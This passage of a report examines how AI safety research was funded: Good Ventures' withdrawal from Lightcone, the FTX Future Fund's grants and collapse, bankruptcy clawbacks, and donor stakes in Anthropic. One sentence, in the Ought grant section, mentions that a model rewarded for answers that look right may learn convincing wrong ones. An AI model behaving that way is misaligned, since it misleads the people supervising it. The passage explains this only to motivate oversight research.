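The best-documented case is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist discussion site LessWrong and a conference campus called Lighthaven. In 2024, by Lightcone's account, Good Ventures stopped accepting any recommendation to fund it, even though the argument for funding LessWrong did not rest only on building a community. Open Philanthropy had already begun to pull back. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. An exit grant gives an organisation time to find other donors or wind down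 its work.

Lightcone's second large funder, the Future Fund, had gone bankrupt. That left the SFF, which recommended $513,500 for Lightcone in 2024. The SFF could not easily recommend more, partly because about half of its recommenders usually had to sit out decisions on Lightcone, whose staff they knew. Lightcone very roughly estimated that it could count on about one-sixth of the support it had in 2022.

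Lightcone had already cut its spending during 2023 from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. Two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, each gave it $1 million to help it through that year. Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million in 2024 from the events it hosted, against costs of $2.6 million including interest. A public appeal also brought in at least $1.6 million. A year later, Lightcone had to appeal again. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) put the need at about $2 million and showed $1,457,155 raised.

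Most of the cuts came before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal, so the withdrawal can't have caused those. But it ruled out the most obvious way to recover from them. Lightcone survived with a well-known website, a building to rent out and rich admirers. A small research group without these would have found it much harder to survive.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, blames Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, he dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024. He argued that a good project with little risk to Moskovitz's reputation could then no longer get funding unless the low risk was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka had lost funding and was not a neutral source. The hosts called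 the episode one-sided and had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own, but it sent a written reply instead.

Moskovitz thought "reputation" was too narrow a word for his concerns. He felt responsible for what his money did, and defending grants he did not believe in took his attention and energy. He also objected to the rationalists' habits of discussion, which he thought made room for fringe opinions. He wrote that he could not set the EA community's norms but could control whether he fuelled them.

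He believed that giving the money to an intermediary would not have relieved him of this responsibility. Many people in San Francisco resented him for supporting a controversial district attorney. His only link to the district attorney was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed the man.

The accounts differ on Moskovitz's motives, but they agree that many of Open Philanthropy's employees still wanted to work with Lightcone, and Moskovitz acknowledged that they disagreed with him. This mattered more to recipients than his motives did. The donor's opposition was enough to end funding, even though the people whose job was to judge the work had not turned against it.

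In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects, case by case. A reversal after a year or more doesn't help a team that has already broken up.

### Finding other donors

When the withdrawal became public, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

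Such a limit makes outside money more valuable. Suppose a policy institute accepts at most half of its budget from Good Ventures. When another donor gives it $1 million, it can accept a further $1 million from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving described this as an implicit match of roughly one-to-one, and it had occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches as well. If the institute's limit were a third, each outside dollar would allow only 50 cents more from Good Ventures. If the outside donor withdraws its $1 million, the institute also has to give up $1 million from Good Ventures to stay within its limit of half.

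Policy groups have a further reason to look for other donors, one that more money from Good Ventures would not address. Coefficient Giving argued that the source of a group's funding affects its influence, so right-of-centre groups benefit from right-of-centre donors and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones.

Coefficient Giving also told potential donors that it could typically find them projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones Good Ventures was funding in AI safety. It had an interest in giving a high figure because it wanted to recruit donors. Part of the gap comes from matching and from the special value of independent money, but part of it comes from projects that the staff thought worth funding and Good Ventures did not. If the staff could have spent Good Ventures' money on whatever they rated highest, they would have funded the best of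 those projects first, and the gap would have shrunk.

Habryka thinks Open Philanthropy was partly to blame for the shortage of alternatives. His organisation helped build the S-process software and ran Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to attract donors besides Tallinn. He says Open Philanthropy declined to pay for this work and discouraged him from doing it. Others found its decision reasonable, since Tallinn already wanted to give and could pay for his own system. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged Habryka. He recalled that when FTX appeared, he felt a wider range of donors was on its way, and that he became fixated on the problem once FTX was gone.

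### Whether the money shaped the research

If a field's research resembles its donors' opinions, the donors may have selected people who already agreed with them, or people who needed the money may have changed what they studied or kept quiet about what they thought. Critics of concentrated funding usually have the second explanation, influence, in mind, but much of their evidence fits selection just as well.

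Open Philanthropy openly chose grants based largely on the applicant. Toner wrote that it found a grant particularly compelling when the applicant seemed unusually competent or "aligned with our values" and had a reasonable idea but too little money. If the applicant was strong enough, staff did not worry much about whether they found the idea strong. This gave recipients a good deal of freedom once staff had judged them sound, and made that judgement decisive.

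The SFF's 2024 round gives some idea of how much the choice of judges matters. The fund ran three groups of recommenders in parallel: a Main Track of six people, and Freedom and Fairness Tracks of three each. The Freedom Track's published recommendations add up to about $3.3 million. Roughly $1.8 million of that, or 55 percent, went to 22 organisations for which the Main Track recommended nothing, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All 22 had received a small advance called a Speculation Grant, which made them eligible in every track.

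With one donor and largely the same applicants, different evaluators would have funded a noticeably different field. But the Main Track may have given some applicants nothing only because its money ran out first, and the tracks' evaluators may have been looking for different things. The Fairness Track's choices overlapped even less with the Main Track's, but most of the Fairness Track's recipients had no Speculation Grant, so the Main Track may never have considered them.

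The withdrawal of 2024 is better evidence that donors influenced which work went ahead. Normally nobody can tell whether a project was funded because the donor liked it or because it was good. In this case, many of the grantmakers kept their opinion of the work while the donor's willingness to pay changed, and funding changed with it. This does not show that any researcher altered a result to please Good Ventures. A donor can change the make-up of a field by leaving some of its questions unfunded, even if everyone who remains is candid.

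It is harder to establish whether people also held back criticism. Habryka told Moskovitz that the new policy had made Open Philanthropy's own staff more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced an unintended chilling effect and offered to try to reduce it. But he did not work in the office and was relying on Habryka's impression, so his concession adds little independent evidence. He also said that he would explain fewer of his decisions in future, because every explanation gave people in the movement something new to attack.

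Zvi Mowshowitz described a subtler pressure. He is not an effective altruist and has serious disagreements with the movement, but he served as a recommender in an earlier SFF round that distributed $9.6 million. He concluded that applicants did well if they fitted an established cause, told a familiar story about how their work would help, mixed with insiders and avoided associations that made evaluators uncomfortable. More than half of the money went to applicants with explicit EA branding, although the SFF has no formal connection with the movement. An ambitious applicant who understood this would adapt without being asked. Mowshowitz was reporting what he had seen evaluators reward, but he did not measure whether applicants changed their plans.

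After he published these criticisms, he was a recommender again in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also lists him. This counts in the donors' favour, because Tallinn was evidently willing to let a public critic direct some of his money. Open Philanthropy funded critics too, at least for a time. Lightcone received millions from it even though Habryka had long disagreed with parts of its strategy.

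The donors' defenders have two further replies. First, hardly anyone else was paying for AI safety research when Open Philanthropy looked into it in 2015, so in many cases the alternative to a grant from Moskovitz and Tuna was no research at all. A more varied set of donors would have been better, but the couple did not displace one. Second, grantmakers and researchers had read the same books and argued on the same forums for years, so they might well have agreed on what to study even without the grants.

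The way Open Philanthropy made grants supports these replies up to a point. Much of its money was general support, which recipients could spend as they saw fit, and most recipients did not have to file reports. A funder who wanted to steer individual findings would have asked for more control. But this freedom matters less to an organisation that will need its grant renewed in two years, because it can guess what might endanger the renewal even if the contract doesn't list it.

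Researchers could test whether grants influenced scientists by following the same people over time. If donors only chose people whose work they already favored, a scientist's topics and public criticisms should stay much the same when a grant begins and when it ends. If the money influenced scientists, their topics and criticisms should shift, and more so among those with no other income. The collapse of FTX and the withdrawal of 2024 would help with this test because they took away money for reasons unrelated to what most recipients had written.

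Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would also help, since the two groups should have been very similar beforehand. The SFF may have unintentionally set up something close to an experiment, because it chose recommenders partly by chance and some applicants happened to draw a sympathetic one. If the fund kept lists of the recommender candidates it did not choose, a researcher could estimate how the money affected the lucky applicants' later work.

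None of these methods would easily detect a paper that its author decided not to write. That would require an anonymous survey asking researchers what they had dropped or softened, with the same questions put to people in similar fields with many funders. The other tests require applications, scores and internal write-ups, most of which the funders hold. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant, and it publishes only basic facts about most of them. SFF recommenders may publish their own scores if they protect colleagues who wish to remain anonymous, but they are not required to.

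## The FTX Future Fund, its collapse and the claims for repayment

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and, according to its launch announcement, could in principle have given up to $1 billion. It tried to answer most applicants within two weeks and approved at least one grant within a day, while Open Philanthropy typically took one to three months to investigate a grant.

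Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, was the Future Fund's chief executive. At first he ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. Avital Balwit had joined them by June. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed, and all three later pleaded guilty to fraud.

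The team treated the first year as a series of experiments to learn which ways of giving could absorb very large sums, how much staff time each took, and whether any found projects that existing funders had missed.

### The open call, the regrantors and the staff

For three weeks in March 2022, anyone could apply to the fund, and more than 1,700 did. A first reviewer scored each proposal out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and that group included roughly 60 of the 69 proposals the fund accepted.

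The team had hoped the call would reach founders of technology companies who were sympathetic to its aims but outside the movement. Most of the proposals it liked came from people who were already in the movement or worked on the same problems. It had also asked for projects that could start small and grow very large, but instead received requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars up front. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to hear of the call and write a plan. If so, the call shows little about how many such founders there were.

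The second method was regranting, which gives chosen individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program*, announced a pilot with 21 people and typical budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April there were more than 100 regrantors, some with as little as $100,000, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a trial lasting until the autumn. A regrantor proposed a grant, and the staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The staff assigned people to the two roles partly at random to compare the results.

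Regrantors can act on knowledge that a central office doesn't have. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, before Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer.

The staff also made grants to projects they had come across themselves. Prizes were still a minor activity by June. The fund had paid for a $900,000 blogging prize and a $100,000 contest for essays criticising effective altruism, and it planned to test more prizes.

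The team posted an update that month on the forum run by CEA, counting 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The averages below are calculated from the team's figures, and the columns don't add up exactly because the amounts are rounded.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Amount | Average | Amount under the AI heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | $5M |
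| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | $380,000 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | $500,000 | $20M |

The fund described its first strategies as highly decentralised, but its own staff had found the projects that received more than half of the money. Forty-one large awards accounted for $109 million. The fund awarded $132 million in about three and a half months, an annual rate of about $450 million, which is slightly more than Todd's 2021 estimate for the whole movement across all causes.

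The total is uncertain because it may include money that the fund had promised but not yet paid. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Future Fund* puts grants over the fund's lifetime at only around $100 million.

### Grants for AI safety

AI accounted for 76 of the 262 awards and $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. Building up effective altruism received $34 million and biosecurity $30 million. The AI figure only approximates spending on AI safety, since the fund could file related work under other categories. For example, a $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists covered both AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers. McAleese's figure of $32 million also includes grants made after the update.

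The largest AI grant among the regrants was $5 million for Ought, a research organisation that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. This was almost half of the $11 million that regrantors directed to AI, and the other 59 AI grants averaged about $100,000. If developers reward a system only for answers that look right, it may learn to produce convincing wrong ones. Ought wanted systems to work through steps that people could inspect, so that people could still supervise them as the tasks became harder.

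Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million through the open call to work with students and collaborators on the theory of alignment, which concerns how to make AI systems pursue their designers' goals. The staff singled out his application as one they might not otherwise have considered, and they had hoped the call would bring in such applications.

In the third example, the fund tried to bring new people into the field. It gave up to $490,000 to ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer programme to teach machine learning and AI safety to up to 100 students, or about $4,900 per student. It also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer study and research, most of it on AI safety. Students had few other sources of support if a payment failed to arrive.

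### The argument about fast spending

Giving so much so quickly could lead evaluators to make worse decisions, and people who cared mainly about the money might learn what to say to get it. Readers of the fund's posts raised both worries in 2022, while the money still seemed safe.

When the fund opened, one reader warned that a small team judging many short proposals quickly might rely on the applicants' prestige. Well-known people at elite universities and established EA organisations would then win money they hardly needed, and good newcomers would stop applying. The results of the open call fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that insiders better understood what the fund wanted.

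The argument about opportunists centred on whether to publish the regrantors' names. One reader asked for a list sorted by subject, so that applicants would know whom to contact. Others replied that applicants would study a regrantor's writings and write proposals to match, and that regrantors would begin to suspect every new acquaintance of flattery. One former grantmaker had left the work partly for that reason. But secrecy favoured applicants who already knew a regrantor socially, and it made favouritism harder to detect.

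A public list would also have let applicants try one regrantor after another. If each of the 100 regrantors independently had a 2 percent chance of approving a harmful project, a founder who approached them all would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one approval. The more people who can approve a grant alone, the more the outcome depends on whoever is most easily persuaded. The staff's final check was meant to prevent this, though it usually took no more than three days.

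In defence of the programme, the staff estimated that about 80 percent of the regranted money had gone to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor. The rest, roughly $6 million, depended on the regrantors' judgement alone. The staff also said they would not have known about most of the projects without the regrantors. On these figures, the regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and less by correcting the staff's opinions about what was worth funding. But the staff had chosen the regrantors and were assessing projects only a few months old, so agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that the grants were good.

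The fund paid regrantors for both the volume and the quality of their grants, and rewarded them if it later supported a project they had started. Paying for volume gave regrantors a reason to spend, but evidently did not push all of them to do so, since more than half had made no grants by June. The staff noticed more opportunism in the open call, where many applicants had altered their projects to fit the fund's published interests.

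Some university administrators wanted the foundation's full name and address before they could process an application, and a representative of the University of California, Irvine wrote that the university could not confirm the foundation's charitable status. These checks were routine and did not express suspicion of fraud. Forum users mostly debated whether the recipients deserved the money, and gave much less attention to whether the donors had it.

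### November 2022

FTX and Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried founded before FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 after misusing customers' money. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) dates the resignation to 11 November, but Reynolds's article appeared early that morning and said the team had resigned on Thursday the 10th.

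In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its committed grants. They offered to help grantees in a personal capacity and set up an email address for them.

People who had accepted grants but were still waiting for the money felt the loss immediately. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes a Cambridge doctoral candidate who had to leave his programme in the philosophy of computer science. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had each won more than $100,000, and university-linked projects had won over $13 million in total.

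Grantees who had already received their money had to decide what to do with it. In early February 2023, FTX's new management asked recipients of payments to return them by the end of the month. The request did not refer directly to the Future Fund, and none of the fund's grantees had yet received a formal demand.

Grantees disagreed about what they owed. Some argued that a researcher who had done the agreed work had earned the pay and should keep it, as an employee would, and that only unspent money raised a moral problem. Others thought stolen money belonged to its victims whatever the recipient had done since. Even a grantee who wanted to return money had reason to be careful about how she did it. If she wrote to FTX's managers that the grant rightfully belonged to FTX's creditors, the managers might later quote the letter to demand all of it, including what she had spent or paid in tax.

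The collapse also set off an argument about who should have seen it coming. In comments beneath the resignation letter, people who had worked at Alameda described a bitter split in 2018, after which many of the staff left. Some recalled poor financial controls and very large risks; another former employee thought part of this account was exaggerated. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone wrote that almost every leader of the movement he had talked to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. None of them had expected large-scale fraud. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard little more than that the split had been hard. Those who heard the warnings passed them on in private, often because they feared retaliation, and other people in the movement went on promoting him.

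### How a bankrupt company recovers a gift

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property passes into an estate, which its managers must preserve for the company's creditors. John J. Ray III took on this job at FTX. The US Bankruptcy Code lets an estate undo certain payments the company made before filing, so that a few recipients don't keep money that is owed to other creditors. The Code has separate rules for different kinds of payment, each covering a different period before the filing.

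A *preference*, under section 547, is a payment to a creditor for an existing debt, made while the company was insolvent, that gives the creditor more than it would get in a liquidation. Suppose a failing company owes ten suppliers $100,000 each. It pays one in full a week before filing for bankruptcy, and the other nine later receive $30,000 each. The estate can take back the $100,000 and let the favoured supplier share the remaining assets with the others. The rule covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it if the recipient was an insider, such as a director. For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022.

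Most Future Fund grantees faced little risk from this 90-day rule, although The Deep Dive presented it as the risk to them. The rule rarely applies to a gift, because the company didn't owe the recipient anything before it gave. It could apply to a late instalment of a grant if the original agreement had created a binding debt. Most grantees were much more exposed to the rules on *fraudulent transfers*.

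Under section 548, an estate can recover a payment made in the two years before the filing if the company made it to cheat or delay its creditors. The estate can also recover a payment from that period without proving intent, as a constructive fraudulent transfer. It must show that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value in return, and that the company either was insolvent at the time or was left with too little capital or with debts it could not pay.

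A gift fits the second ground closely. When FTX gave money to a laboratory, it might have gained goodwill, but it received no property that could help repay its customers. This ground can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate and the recipient could still dispute whether FTX was already insolvent on the day it paid.

In 1998, Congress protected ordinary donations to churches and charities from claims on this second ground, within certain limits. The protection covers only gifts from individuals, so recipients of money from a company can't rely on it.

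Section 544 also lets the estate use state law, and most states allow four years for claims of this kind. The estate could therefore try to recover gifts made as early as November 2018. It had to sue by 11 November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing.

A recipient that shows it took the money in good faith can keep an amount equal to the value it gave the company in exchange. A designer who charged FTX $50,000 for a website worth $50,000 could use this defence. It protects charities much less than commercial suppliers, because a nonprofit that spent $50,000 on AI safety research did real work that benefited the public rather than FTX. Neither recipient could keep the money merely because it had already spent it.

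People who had received the money from a nonprofit were in a better position than the nonprofit itself. Under section 550, the estate can pursue later recipients too, but they may keep the money if they gave value for it, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment could be undone. A researcher who had earned a salary from the nonprofit would have a strong case.

### A $1 million grant

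Suppose FTX paid a research nonprofit $1 million on 15 June 2022, and the nonprofit had spent half of it on salaries by the time FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The payment came 149 days before the filing, which is outside the 90-day period for preferences but within the two-year period for fraudulent transfers. If a court finds that FTX was insolvent in June and received nothing of value, the nonprofit owes the full $1 million, although it has only $500,000 left.

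The two sides would probably settle, and the nonprofit's ability to pay would affect the result as much as the law would. For example, both might think the estate has an 80 percent chance of winning, and a lawsuit might cost each of them $100,000. If the nonprofit had no other money, it would have $400,000 left for the estate to collect after paying its lawyers.

If the case goes to court, the estate can expect to gain $220,000 (0.8 × $400,000 − $100,000) and the nonprofit can expect to lose $420,000 (0.8 × $400,000 + $100,000). Any settlement between these sums leaves both better off than a trial.

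If a rich donor would cover any judgment against the nonprofit, the estate could collect the whole $1 million, and the range rises to between $700,000 and $900,000. A donor who offers to rescue a grantee therefore also makes the grantee a more attractive target, and part of the donor's money goes to the bankrupt company's creditors.

For a student who received $20,000, the estate's expected recovery is at most $16,000, far less than a lawsuit would cost. The estate therefore has no financial reason to sue, but the student may not know that and may spend two years worrying.

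### Repayments and settlements

Effective Ventures made the largest repayment of any organisation in the movement. It was a pair of charities, one in the United States and one in Britain, that served as the legal home of CEA, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement with the American charity for more than $22.5 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). Effective Ventures then announced that the two charities had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.54 million and the British one $4,246,503.

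Habryka drew attention to the court filing, number 3745 in the case, in a forum post, and readers worked through its details. The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate gave up its claim to that money as part of the deal. Counting those earlier gifts, the estate recovered about 89 percent of what the charity had received. One reader thought the 2018 payments were harder to recover because they were more than four years old and because it was much less clear that Alameda was insolvent at the time.

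Much of the money had been intended for purposes other than AI safety. Most of the American charity's share was for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, with $2.5 million for a fellowship for high-school students and about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective Ventures said it had paid the settlement with money from FTX and money that other donors had agreed to use for this purpose, but it did not name those donors. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If so, Moskovitz and Tuna's money helped repay FTX's creditors.

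Mintz, a law firm hired by Effective Ventures, found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details of the investigation, so outsiders largely cannot check the finding. Britain's Charity Commission carried out a separate inquiry (Protos, *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*). Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations over one to two years, because the collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many in one legal structure.

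The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, chose to return its grant. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the $1.25 million belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would hold the money until it could return it responsibly. It said the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. In 2024 it reported that it had returned the grant to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

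Open Philanthropy awarded ARC $1,250,000 in November 2022 for two years of general support. The matching amount and date suggest that the grant replaced the FTX money, though Open Philanthropy did not describe it that way.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which later organised a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI, had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the estate told the court on 25 October 2023 that CAIS had refused to account for the money voluntarily. The estate said that a phone call in August and emails in early October had settled nothing, and that CAIS had not answered a formal request made on 10 October. CAIS had not replied to PYMNTS when the article appeared. The filing sought documents and information, which an estate needs before deciding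 whether to sue, and did not establish that CAIS owed anything.

Lightcone Infrastructure's dispute with the estate was harder to settle because Lightcone had spent the money. Lightcone says it received about $4 million and had spent nearly all of it on shared offices and two discussion sites by the time FTX failed. It says it offered the estate a large part of its cash and assets, more than the FTX money it had neither spent nor legally committed, and that the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer. The estate then took the matter to court, and a critic of Lightcone pointed to the estate's complaint that Lightcone had not responded to several attempts to contact it.

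The court papers list payments on six dates in 2022 to the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity through which Lightcone received its grants. The payments in March and July were made more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, and those of 18 August, 20 September and 3 October within 90 days of it. All of them fell within the two-year period for fraudulent transfer claims.

Habryka already distrusted Bankman-Fried when he accepted the grants. In a comment on Beckstead and colleagues' letter, he explained that he was willing to take money from people who seemed immoral to him because it left better donors with more money for other projects. He had also expected more freedom from FTX than from other funders. He had preferred a different lender for a loan to buy property because he did not want a long-term tie to FTX. His reasoning for accepting the grants holds if a gift is final once paid.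 But clawback law makes a gift from a failing company more like a loan that the lender can call in without warning, and a nonprofit with no money left to repay it is in the worst position.

Organisations outside AI safety faced similar claims. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University would return all its FTX gifts, which the estate put at about $5.5 million, paid between November 2021 and May 2022. Stanford is wealthy enough to replace that sum easily. In October 2024 the estate settled with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and a bank, Evolve, for about $21 million in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). Evolve accounted for $12.77 million, leaving about $8 million for the foundation.

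By then the estate had less need of the charities' money because, as ABI reported, cryptocurrency prices and the value of FTX's shares in Anthropic had risen. Samin (2024), in *FTX expects to return all customer money; clawbacks may go away*, shared a New York Times article about whether the claims would lapse if FTX repaid everyone. Grantees had some legal basis for hoping they would, because the Bankruptcy Code allows an estate to recover payments only for its own benefit. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to repay customers in full, as Fortune (2024) noted, though the plan valued their holdings at the low prices of November 2022. Later that month, the estate nevertheless asked the court to approve the Silicon Valley settlement.

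### Relief for grantees

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose Future Fund grants had failed. Under one part of the programme, it recommended $753,162 to help individuals with career transitions. It recorded grants to affected organisations separately, so this sum is only part of the relief.

Even so, the sum was substantial for the people it was meant for. By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 119 awards of less than $50,000, totalling about $2 million. The relief for individuals was more than a third of that, although the recipients were not necessarily the same people. It could cover a researcher's living costs during a job search, but it could not restore a two-year research plan or a doctoral place that someone had already given up.

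The rescue also made the surviving grantees more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Researchers who could once choose between two large funders now had to persuade the staff of one, who suddenly had many more applicants to consider.

### How long the damage lasted

If the Future Fund had kept up its pace of early 2022 and continued to spend 15 percent on AI, it would have given the field about $68 million a year. On this rough projection, the field lost a donor almost as large as Open Philanthropy, to which McAleese attributes $73 million for 2022.

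But FTX could not have kept up that pace honestly, because it had been misusing its customers' money. Once the claims were settled, many of the organisations the fund supported were no worse off financially than if it had never opened, and some had done useful work in the meantime. The people harmed most were those who had turned down jobs, hired staff or left a university because of its promises.

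Total funding for AI safety took about two to three years to recover, so FTX's collapse did not permanently stop rich donors from supporting the field.

Some of the losses lasted longer. Lightcone was still asking the public for money in late 2025. Effective Ventures was dismantling a structure that its projects had shared for years. The Future Fund's staff had planned to review its regranting trial systematically before deciding whether to continue. The trial was due to end in September 2022, and the staff resigned about six weeks after it ended.

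Grantees have only limited ways to protect themselves from another such failure. A nonprofit can ask where a donor's wealth comes from, and Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors after 2022. But outsiders rarely see a private company's accounts, and even FTX's investors missed the fraud. To be safe from a clawback, a nonprofit would have to leave a company's gift unspent for as long as four years. Few small research groups could afford to do that, and donors who give because they think the problem is urgent would be unlikely to want them to.

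## Donors as shareholders in Anthropic

FTX's largest payment connected with AI safety was about $500 million for shares in Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz had bought Anthropic shares a few months earlier.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues founded Anthropic in early 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Amodei had led the work there on the language model GPT-3, with access to more than half of OpenAI's computing power. But according to *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025), other people decided when to release a model, whom to hire and how the company presented itself. The founders wanted a company where they would make those decisions.

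### Why donors bought shares

Computing power was expensive. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that by 2020 he and his future co-founders had come to believe that a fairly simple system gets better at all kinds of mental tasks as developers train it with more computation and data. If so, dangerous abilities may well appear first in the most expensive models, and a group that can't afford such models can't study them directly. GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger than its predecessor, cost tens of millions of dollars, while MIRI's whole budget in 2016 was $1.75 million.

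A very rich donor could still have paid for the computers with a grant. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it has to go back to its donors each time it needs a larger machine, whereas a company can raise money from ordinary investors. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds. That was about half of the $1.45 billion it had raised by mid-2023, according to Vox, less than 4 percent of the nearly $20 billion it had raised by 2025, and half a percent of the $141 billion it had raised by June 2026. The last total comes from Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by the SFF recommender Zvi Mowshowitz.

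Donors could also hope for influence, through votes, a board seat, or founders' tendency to listen to their first backers. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and one of the first investors, told Kantrowitz that nobody investing at that stage knows what the product or the revenue will be, so he had to decide based on the people. He thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist and expected "a very interesting research lab".

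Donors could also invest in Anthropic in the hope of having more to give away later. Suppose a donor has $10 million and can either grant it now or buy shares that have a one-in-ten chance of rising fiftyfold and will otherwise be worthless. The shares are worth $50 million on average, so someone who wants to do the most good on average might take that bet, despite the 90% chance of ending up with nothing to give. Shares in an AI company also pay best if AI advances quickly, which is when a donor worried about AI would most want money for safety work. But a stake that a donor may sell in five years doesn't help a research group that needs a salary paid this year. Moskovitz later moved his stake to a nonprofit, which fits the plan of giving the profit away.

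### The 2021 and 2022 rounds

Companies usually label their funding rounds with letters. Anthropic announced its Series A in May 2021 and its Series B in April 2022.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $124M | $580M |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Others named | Dustin Moskovitz, Jim McClave, Eric Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

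Tallinn, McClave and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in both Anthropic's Series A and its Series B. Three of the six investors named in the Series B ran FTX or Alameda. Kantrowitz writes that a number of effective altruists invested early, when the movement and the company were close.

Anthropic had about 40 employees when it announced the Series B. It planned to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for making large models safer. The round raised five times the total of the AI safety grants McAleese counted for 2022. Anthropic named the investors but did not disclose what each had paid, what share of the company they had bought or whether their shares carried votes. It introduced Bankman-Fried as the chief executive of FTX, and a reader could easily have assumed he was investing his own money.

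The size of his investment became public in November 2022, when a leaked balance sheet listed $500 million for Anthropic among FTX's assets. If all of it went into the Series B, FTX supplied 86 percent of the round and the other investors supplied at most $80 million combined.

The bankruptcy case later revealed that the shares belonged to Alameda Research Ventures, a subsidiary that the estate renamed Clifton Bay Investments. It had paid for them in October 2021, according to Unchained's report on the estate's court motion, about six months before Anthropic announced the round. Anthropic was one of the investments Bankman-Fried made with the misused customer money.

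Press reports differ on how much of Anthropic FTX bought for its $500 million. Kantrowitz gives 13.56 percent, which would value the company at about $3.7 billion. CoinDesk's *Bankers Are Lining Up Buyers for FTX’s 8% Stake in AI Startup* (2024) gives 8 percent, which would value it at $6.25 billion. The higher percentage is more plausible, because investors valued Anthropic at only $4.1 billion in 2023. FTX's stake was down to 8 percent by early 2024, after Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors.

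### How the estate sold its shares

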